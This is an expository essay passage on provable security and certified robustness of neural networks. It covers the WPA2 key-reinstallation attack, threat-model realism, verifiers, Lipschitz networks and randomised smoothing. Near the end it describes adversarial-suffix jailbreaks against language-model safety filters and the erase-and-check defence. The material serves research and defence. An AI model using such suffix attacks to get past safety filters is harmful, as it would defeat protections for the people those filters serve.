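where ⊕ flips each bit of m wherever the keystream has a 1. The receiver computes the same keystream and flips the bits back. If F is good enough and nonces never repeat, this scheme is provably secure against chosen-plaintext attacks.

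The scheme is insecure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Let the two messages be 0000 and 1111. The attacker receives the challenge c, flips its last bit and asks for the decryption of this new ciphertext, which the rules allow because it differs from c. The answer is either 0001 or 1110, so the attacker always knows which message the defender chose.

The chosen-plaintext theorem is still true, because it covers only attackers who cannot ask for decryptions. To protect against attackers who can, designers usually attach to each message a tag that only someone with the key can compute. The receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match, so an attacker who alters the challenge gets only a rejection.

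### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. In its handshake, a device and an access point (usually a router) agree on a fresh key, which an encryption protocol then uses to protect their traffic. The encryption is generally of the type just described, with a tag, and takes its nonces from a counter that starts at zero and goes up with every packet.

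Researchers had analysed both parts. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes the two results, which amount to the following:

- For every attacker who can tamper with and replay messages, the handshake produces a strong key that stays secret.
- For every attacker with a realistic computing budget, the encryption protects the traffic, provided that no nonce repeats under the same key.

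The handshake result dated from 2005. For more than a decade afterwards, according to the slides of Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, nobody found an attack on the handshake apart from guessing the password. Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published one. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The handshake has four messages. When the device receives the third, it installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies with the fourth.
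2. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point blocks the fourth message. Meanwhile, the device starts sending encrypted packets.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its counter to zero.
5. The next packets use nonces, and therefore keystreams, that the device has already used.

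If two packets m₁ and m₂ are encrypted with the same keystream, their ciphertexts satisfy c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂, because the keystream cancels out. An attacker who knows or can guess the contents of one packet can read the other. This is often easy because many packets have predictable contents.

The attack contradicts neither result. The attacker never learns the key. The handshake proof also ruled out forged handshake messages, but the attacker doesn't need to forge any, because the access point resends the third message. The encryption result did not apply once a nonce had repeated. On Android 6, the device responded to the repeated message by installing an all-zero key, but the key from the handshake stayed secret, although the device was no longer using it.

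The 2005 researchers' model left out the moment when the device installs the key. Its attacker was not too weak, since it could already tamper with messages and replay them, but the model could not represent a second installation or what this does to the counter. No theorem connected the handshake to the condition in the encryption result. Such a theorem would have stated that, for every attacker who controls the network, the device never uses the same nonce twice under one key, which was false. Green's explanation is that people had looked closely at each part but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together.

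The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures supported by informal arguments, the standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the pair got around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to exhibit the attacks. It included the handshakes, the encryption, a power-saving mode that had turned out to matter, and an attacker who could exploit repeated nonces. Using an automated prover, they showed that certain later countermeasures protect the keys within that model. They describe the 2005 results as "proof sketches", so the original theorem was less fully proved than its reputation suggested, though the attack gives no reason to think it false.

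### Whether anyone can show that a system is secure

More than ten years without a serious attack had made WPA2 look secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no such record can establish security. He starts from much the same asymmetry as Goodfellow and Papernot's argument about testing. A successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but a lack of attacks cannot show that it is secure, because being secure means that certain events will never happen, and nobody can observe the whole future.

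Herley is mostly interested in what this implies for security advice. Refuting the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be secure would require a shorter password that is secure, and no observation can identify one. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim. So people can always add rules in response to new attacks but can't use evidence to remove any.

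The argument also applies to the first premise of the case for proofs, at least in its strongest form. "Every heuristic defence will eventually be broken" has no deadline, so a defence that has survived for ten years doesn't count against it. The premise avoids this problem if it specifies a time limit and an attacker, as in the tests on language models in the previous section.

Proofs are still partly subject to the asymmetry between attack and defence, because they begin with assumptions about what attackers can do. Herley and van Oorschot write in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that there is "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks.

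The reply is that the useful theorems do not state this. "For every a in A, S keeps P" is a conditional statement about a defined class, and mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinite classes without observing each member. Herley accepts this. His example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel, which is provably secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard enough. The proof shows that the method is sufficient under this assumption. Herley objects to claims that a method is necessary, which this proof does not establish.

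I think the reply succeeds, but the defender must still support a second claim, that real attackers belong to A and the real system behaves like S. This claim is empirical, so a successful attack can refute it, but no length of time without one can confirm it, as Herley says.

Some errors in a threat model are easier to discover than others. If the defender wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, the first attacker who does it exposes the mistake. No attack will reveal the opposite mistake, which is to assume that attackers can do something they can't, such as read every parameter of the network. This second mistake is safer for a guarantee because it only makes A larger than necessary, though the defender may add protection that nobody needed.

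### How realistic the stated attackers are

In machine learning, the empirical claim was poorly supported when Gilmer and colleagues examined it in 2018. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, as measured by some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to obey such rules.

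They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- **Indistinguishable changes:** a person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. They found no convincing real example.
- **Changes that preserve the content:** someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to evade a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large border.
- **Inputs that don't look suspicious:** a person on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that a guard would take for an ordinary face.
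- **Inputs with required content:** a spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and malware can take any form that still does its job.
- **Any input at all:** a thief with a stolen phone can show anything to its face-recognition camera.

They also examined the examples that defence papers usually gave. The most common was an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Such an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over on their own, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

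One test of a defence outside its threat model used an adversarially trained MNIST classifier that many researchers had tried and failed to break within its stated limit, a change of 0.3 per pixel. When the attacker could change background pixels freely, as long as the digit remained clear, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the model.

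This classifier had no certificate, but a certificate for the same limit would not have helped, because the altered images lie far outside that limit. Raising the limit to include them would not work either. A norm ball that large would also contain images of other digits, and the classifier would have to misclassify those images to give the same answer across the whole ball.

Gilmer and colleagues prefer work that starts from an attack people really use. They praise an older spam filter whose designers noticed that spammers misspell suspicious words and built the filter to withstand this. It had no guarantee against other tricks, but it dealt with a problem email providers had at the time.

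Carlini et al. agree with Gilmer et al. that changes that are small as measured by a norm are a poor match for real threats. They still think the problem is worth studying, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This follows if the realistic attacker can also make those small changes. It is less clear if the attacker can only put stickers on a sign and can't control individual pixels. Even where the argument holds, it shows only that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, and a defender who wants to rely on a certificate needs a sufficient condition.

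At the National Academies workshop, Wenke Lee told Zico Kolter, whose method for certifying networks appeared earlier, that an attacker might send something very different from anything the proof covers. Kolter agreed that his proofs hold under a specific threat model, but suggested that a system can perform well even when its assumptions do not exactly match practice. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, another participant, thought it was still unclear whether anyone could validate such approximate models. He wanted researchers to test them against real attacks in many domains.

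## How a proof covers every small change to an input

Norm balls may be the wrong class for many real attackers, but researchers have studied them more than any other class. This makes them the best place to test the second premise, that a proof holds against every attack in its class, however much effort the attacker makes. A ball around an image contains far too many inputs to check one at a time, so researchers instead follow the whole ball through the network at once, bound how fast the network's scores can change, or average the network's answers over noisy copies of the input.

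A network small enough to check by hand helps to compare these methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The margin here is the right class's score minus the wrong class's, so the network is right when the margin is positive. (Raghunathan and colleagues used the opposite sign.) At the input (1, 0.5), both hidden units and the margin equal 0.5.

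### Following intervals through the network

If an attacker may move each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same range. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The margin is therefore at least

0.3 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.1.

This is positive, so the input has a certificate at radius 0.1. The method is called interval bound propagation.

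The true minimum is higher. As long as both hidden units are positive, the margin simplifies to 1.5 − 2x₂, which is never below 0.3 in this ball. The interval calculation underestimates the minimum because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no single input has both values.

At radius 0.15, the same calculation gives 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the input, even though the true minimum is 0.2 and no attack exists. Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning it never certifies something false, because its ranges contain every value the network can produce. But it is incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true statements, such as this one. It can certify this input only up to radius 0.125, although the network is robust up to 0.25.

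In a deep network the excess builds up from layer to layer, and the final range is usually too wide to prove anything unless someone trained the network with this calculation in mind. But the calculation takes only about as much compute as two ordinary runs of the network.

### Exact verification

A verifier can cut the ball into pieces to recover precision that intervals lose. At radius 0.15, x₁ runs from 0.85 to 1.15. If the verifier cuts this range at 1 and repeats the interval calculation for each half, the lower bound on the margin is 0.05 in both. Together the halves cover the ball, so the verifier can now certify the input.

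Cutting every input in half is hopeless for images, because even a small colour photograph with 3,072 numbers would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers therefore usually split on hidden units. In one case the unit's input is negative and it outputs 0, and in the other the unit passes its input on unchanged. Steinhardt wrote the two cases for a unit y = ReLU(x) as linear constraints with a switch b, which is either 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

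x ≤ y ≤ x + bM and 0 ≤ y ≤ (1 − b)M.

Each hidden unit has a switch b. Setting b = 0 makes the unit's output y equal its input x, and setting b = 1 makes y = 0. Once every switch has a value, the network is linear and standard software finds the exact minimum of the margin. This makes the method complete, but n hidden units can give up to 2ⁿ cases. In early tests on networks with 300 nodes, the median check took three to four minutes, but a check could take four hours.

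No known method avoids exponential growth in every case, because deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete. The reason is that a logic puzzle can be written as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not-B or C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. This clause becomes the hidden unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which equals 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. The second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs, which is 0 only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that decides whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0 therefore solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would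 give a fast method for every problem in NP.

This does not make every instance hard. A competition for verifiers included 100 puzzles encoded in much this way, each with up to 100 variables, and at least two verifiers solved them all.

### Relaxations and the 2026 competition

A relaxation replaces each ReLU's graph with a simpler shape that contains it. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the graph is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the simpler shape is the triangle with those corners. The triangle also includes points that aren't on the graph, such as outputs up to 0.5 at input 0, where the ReLU gives 0. But it needs only linear constraints and no switches, so a computer can quickly minimise the margin over the relaxed network, and the result is a valid lower bound on the true margin. Wong and Kolter's method uses this triangle.

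Unlike intervals, the relaxation accounts for h₁ and h₂ both depending on x₁. In the small network it gives the exact minimum at both radii, because neither ReLU's input reaches zero. The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues used is often tighter on networks where many ReLU inputs can cross zero, but it takes more computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, tested on networks of about a million parameters or fewer.

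The leading verifiers combine these ideas by relaxing first and splitting only where the bound is inconclusive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 such tools did on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so AI has made verifiers, as well as attacks, easier to write.

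The 94% is weak evidence about large networks. Almost a third of the problems concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, chose 60 problems about image classifiers so that they would include hard cases, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them. On the same set, a simple program that relaxes without splitting found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

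Some tools also returned incorrect results or no valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A program can therefore give a false guarantee even when the method it implements is sound.

### Networks trained to earn certificates

Much of the progress since 2018 has come from changing the network instead of the verifier. Certified training computes an upper bound on the worst-case error within the ball and adjusts the network to lower it. The crude interval bound works better in training than tighter relaxations do. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the parameters change, which makes them harder to minimise.

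The best recent methods combine the interval bound with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network on adversarial examples, without trying to make it provably robust. A "student" network with the same architecture then learns to imitate the teacher's answers while keeping its own interval bounds tight. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and tried to certify them with α,β-CROWN. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of slightly larger ones in 200 classes. Radii are measured in brightness levels out of 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every number in the image change by up to eight levels.

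| Images and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
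| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 65% and Wong and Kolter reached 94%, so this problem is now nearly solved.

A network's true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between its last two figures. For the student at 8/255, that is between 35.84% and 36.69%. A far better attack, such as those AI agents now design, could lower its measured accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points, so the second premise holds in this case.

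For the teacher at the same radius, the interval runs from roughly 0% to 41.99%. The zero comes from a small test in which the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and could not prove any of them robust. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can tell. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also almost 20 percentage points higher, and a defender who chooses the student gives up that extra accuracy in exchange for the guarantee.

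Larger networks widen this gap between apparent and provable robustness. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The highest certified accuracy at that radius in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39%, from the SortNet network.

A faster verifier could sometimes raise a network's certified accuracy without any change to the network, because images left undecided when the verifier runs out of time don't count as certified. Ladner and colleagues list two classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The narrower one has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, slightly above the student's, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images. The wider one is more accurate on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy is only 60.28%, with 14.33% of the images undecided. If all of those were proved robust, its certified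 accuracy would be almost 75%.

### Bounding how fast the scores can change

SortNet belongs to a family of networks whose certificates are computed with a single division. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L × r. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at the original input, it stays positive at every input less than m/L away.

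In the small network, with l2 distance, the margin changes fastest where both hidden units are positive. There it equals 1.5 − 2x₂, so L is 2. The margin at (1, 0.5) is 0.5, and the certified radius is

0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

This happens to be exact, since the margin reaches zero at (1, 0.75). The defender needs to find L only once. Each input then requires one run of the network and one division.

Finding L exactly is hard for a large network, so designers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. This bound too is exact in the small network, where the first layer stretches every direction by √2, the ReLUs add no stretch, and the last step contributes another √2, for a product of 2. In most networks, though, a layer stretches some directions much more than others. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and divides x₂ by 10, and the next does the reverse. Each has constant 10,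 so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The certified radius would be a hundred times too small. The error compounds over dozens of layers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call such bounds vacuous for standard networks.

The remedy is to build networks from layers that stretch all directions equally. Orthogonal matrices do this because they only rotate and reflect, but ordinary training steps soon make them lose this property. Earlier methods corrected for this with heavy computation, which kept most of these networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead choose each step so that the matrix stays almost exactly orthogonal, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. Their network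 combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its internal values sideways or up and down, which also preserves distances.

This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one model classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at l2 radius 36/255. A model trained separately for radius 1 classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier result they list at that radius. Accuracy was still rising as the networks grew.

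These radii are small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker with an l2 budget of 36/255 could change one number by 36 brightness levels, or every number by less than a tenth of a level.

Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to detect attacks. In the small network, an attacker who moves an input by at most 0.1 can change the margin by at most 0.2. An attack that turns a right answer into a wrong one must therefore move the margin from above zero to between 0 and −0.2. A defender who refuses every input with a margin within 0.2 of zero catches every such attack. The original input, with its margin of 0.5, still gets an answer.

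For standard networks, L has to be estimated near each input, so the guarantee covers only some cases. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors rejected every attack tested, and between 62% and 82% of those rejections had a formal certificate. The detectors' main weakness is that they can also refuse clean images. In one test at radius 0.5, a detector refused 93.6% of them. Adversarial training of the classifier cut this to 32.2%, which would still be too high for most services.

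### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, the technique behind Microsoft's 2019 headline, requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Take any classifier f, add random noise to the input many times, and return the class that f gives most often. The result is a new classifier g. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every number in the input. If f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives class A to every input within l2 distance

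R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is 1.16.

The theorem holds because noise blurs the difference between nearby inputs. When an attacker moves x, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. If the classifier assigns 99% of the old cloud to one class, it must also assign part of the new cloud to that class.

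The worst case is the region that contains 99% of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. It leaves out the points that have become relatively more common, which are the ones farthest in the direction of the attack. This region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary, 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from x in that direction. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, makes this precise. As the input moves towards the boundary, the probability of class A falls, but it is still at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1. At 1.16 it may fall to one half, where g could change its answer. Since f might have such a boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

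The defender does not know p and has to estimate it by running f on noisy copies. Suppose all n copies get the same class. At 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.001^(1/n), which gives these radii for σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

A hundred times as much computation raises the radius by only about 55%, and the radius is smaller for other inputs, where some copies get a different class. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input are usually needed. That is far too slow for a self-driving car, which must classify each camera frame in milliseconds.

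The estimate can also be wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may overstate p, and an attacker who can submit the same input a thousand times has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one of these. Hu and colleagues conclude that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strong, because a much lower error rate reduces the radius fairly little. If the model gives the same answer for all 10,000 copies, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 1.60 to 1.43. The computation needed for the runs is a more serious obstacle.

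### Results for smoothing

The theorem allows any classifier, but p will be low if f cannot recognise noisy images. Defenders used to solve this by training f on noisy images. A newer approach passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, then gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The two together count as f, so the theorem still applies. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this approach to reach a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. This is higher than LipNeXt's 41.2%, which was for a radius less than a third as large. However, LipNeXt's certificates carry no chance of sampling error and take far less computation.

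Two papers from 2025 refine this design. Cleaned images differ subtly from real photographs, especially when the noise was strong, and the classifier may do worse on them. Training the classifier to handle these differences raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, the diffusion model starts from pure noise, and the program steers it towards the input in many small steps. The proof uses methods from differential privacy to add up how much each step depends on the input.

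Lin and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing the many noisy runs with an approximate formula for how noise affects the network's scores. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, the formula treats most of the network as if it were linear near the input, so their confidence bound applies to samples from the approximate distribution, not to the network's real answers on noisy images. Because a certificate needs a number that is never too high, and an approximation can be, their radii are better read as estimates until someone bounds the approximation's error.

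### Why smoothing protects poorly against changes to every pixel

An l2 certificate also implies one in the l-infinity norm, but a weak one. If every number in an image with d numbers changes by ε, the l2 distance is ε√d. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an l2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only

1.16 / 388 ≈ 0.003 ≈ 0.76/255.

Standard image files store brightness in whole levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. An attacker who has to submit such a file and keep each change within 0.76/255 cannot change anything. The l2 certificate covers more than this suggests, since it would still cover a change of one level in about 88,000 of the 150,528 numbers.

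Stronger noise does not make the method work. Guaranteeing 8/255 in the l-infinity norm would require an l2 radius of about 12.2. With p = 0.99, this requires σ = 5.2, which means the noise has a standard deviation more than five times the full range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything in such an image.

In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that guarantees l-infinity radius ε for every possible f must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d in almost every pixel. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise already grows at this rate, so other distributions can improve only the constant factor. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that the best l-infinity certificates from smoothing come from converting l2 certificates.

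The result applies only to proofs that use nothing about f except how often it gives each class. It does not cover methods that use the network's internal structure. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders. SortNet, which reaches 40.39%, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l-infinity norm itself, so it needs no conversion from another norm.

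### When the defender does not know the right answer

Certified accuracy is measured on test images with known labels. A deployed classifier receives unlabelled inputs, some of which may already be attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a wrong answer can also have a certificate.

If an attacker moves the small network's input from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.9), the margin falls to −0.3 and the network gives a wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. The original certificate was still correct, because it covered changes only up to 0.25 and the attacker moved the input by 0.4. But a defender who sees only the altered input receives a wrong answer with a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates therefore cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, and that users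 who expect a guarantee may drop other protections.

A certificate on a received input can be useful even if an attacker may already have altered that input. Suppose attackers can move an input by at most 0.1, and the received input has a certified radius of 0.15. The original input lies within that radius, so the network would have given it the same answer. This means no attack changed the answer, though the network may have been wrong from the start. The conclusion depends on real attackers staying within the 0.1 limit.

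Cullen and colleagues also warn against publishing certificates. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the inputs within it, which makes the search for an adversarial example more efficient. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### How far the methods reach towards language models

Size is the first obstacle to verifying language models. Exact verifiers handle transformers with tens of thousands of parameters, while large language models have billions. Text also consists of separate words, which can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.1.

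One way to avoid both problems is to verify a small classifier that sits next to the language model, as in the competition's text problems. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A classifier with 128 hidden units then decides whether the sentence is of a certain type, such as a medical question. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with typing errors, different words or new phrasing, and found the smallest box that contains all their lists of numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

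Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662. Neither outcome translates directly into a statement about sentences, because a failure may lie at a point in the box that no sentence produces, and a rewording the researchers did not generate may land outside a box where the property held. The proofs also leave out Sentence-BERT, which is thousands of times larger than the classifier.

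Smoothing can handle models of any size, because it only needs to run them. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that look at an image and write an answer. The theorem requires a fixed list of outcomes, so a second classifier sorts the answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless. The certificate then guarantees that small changes to the image will not change the category. The model must write a whole answer for each of the many noisy copies of the image, so the paper's analysis of how slowly the radius shrinks with fewer copies matters a great deal in practice.

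In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which gives the most direct guarantee for text so far and doesn't rely on distances between lists of numbers. It defends against attacks that append a string of nonsense to a harmful request. Language models read text in short units called tokens. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20. The defender runs a safety filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, and refuses the request if the filter flags any version. One of these 21 versions is the original request without the attacker's addition, so the attack fails if the filter would have flagged that request on its own.

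With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. The argument does not depend on how the filter works internally, so it holds for a filter of any size. The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. If the 20 tokens could appear anywhere in a 100-token text, the defender would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions. Each additional check also adds a chance of refusing a harmless request.

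The guarantee is only as good as the filter's judgement of the request without any added text, and that judgement is unproven. The proof covers only additions to the request, so it does not apply if an attacker changes even one word of the request itself.

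## When small distance and unchanged meaning come apart

A certificate for a norm ball guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball. What a defender needs is a right answer to whatever the attacker sends. To get from one to the other, two more things have to be true:

1. Every input in the ball has the same true label as the input at its centre, where the true label is the class that people would assign.
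2. Every harmful alteration the attacker can make lies in the ball.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that no attacker confined to the ball can push a classifier's accuracy below its certified accuracy. Unusually, they state both conditions as assumptions in the theorem. The third premise of the case for proofs, that the class of attacks can be defined to include those that matter, is true for norm balls only if both conditions hold.

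### Digits that change class inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the first condition on a published MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for l-infinity changes of up to 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit look more like it while staying within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

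Forty people then labelled these digits, which were mixed with ordinary ones. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. This happened for 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-made ones.

The classifier still gave the original label to 96% of the program's digits, much as its certificates guaranteed, but it agreed with the people on only about 60% of them. (The paper gives 60% in its introduction and 63% in its results section. The second figure fits better with the 37% that changed class.) On the hand-made digits, it agreed with the people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

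These errors follow from the certificates, because a classifier that gives one answer throughout a ball must misclassify any other digits the ball contains.

A limit of 0.4 is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. It lets an attacker dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4. At 0.5, the attacker could turn any image into the same uniform grey. That grey image would lie in the ball around every image, so no classifier could correctly classify both a 3 and a 5 and have certificates for both at that radius.

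A classifier with such a defect can still do well on ordinary tests. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. If the original pixels were pure black or white, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so the classifier looks extremely robust. Yet two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after rounding. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black-and-white, so a test on MNIST never includes the greyish images that would expose the defect.

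This weakens Mangal and colleagues' pre-emptive defence of their assumption. They call it mild because, in standard datasets, images of different classes lie at least twice the attack radius apart. Digits of different classes that earned correct certificates at 0.4 do lie that far apart, since otherwise the image halfway between two of them would need two different answers. But people's labels still changed inside the balls around those digits, so the distance between images in a dataset doesn't determine how people would label the images between them.

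The problem also occurs at limits below 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks for increasingly large limits, and as the limit grew, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less often. Even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

Certificates for colour images cover much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. The l-infinity certificates for CIFAR-10 described earlier stop at 8/255. The first condition therefore probably holds for most colour images at the radii certifiable today, but it would start to fail at much larger ones.

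### Why a better distance would not solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to measure distance in a way that matches human judgement, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The proof measures the distance from a new image to one labelled example of each digit. Suppose people would call the new image a 7. Only the example 7 has the same label, so by definition it is the closest. A program that returns the label of the closest example is therefore always right. Anyone who had the distance measure and ten labelled images would have solved digit recognition, including for attacked digits.

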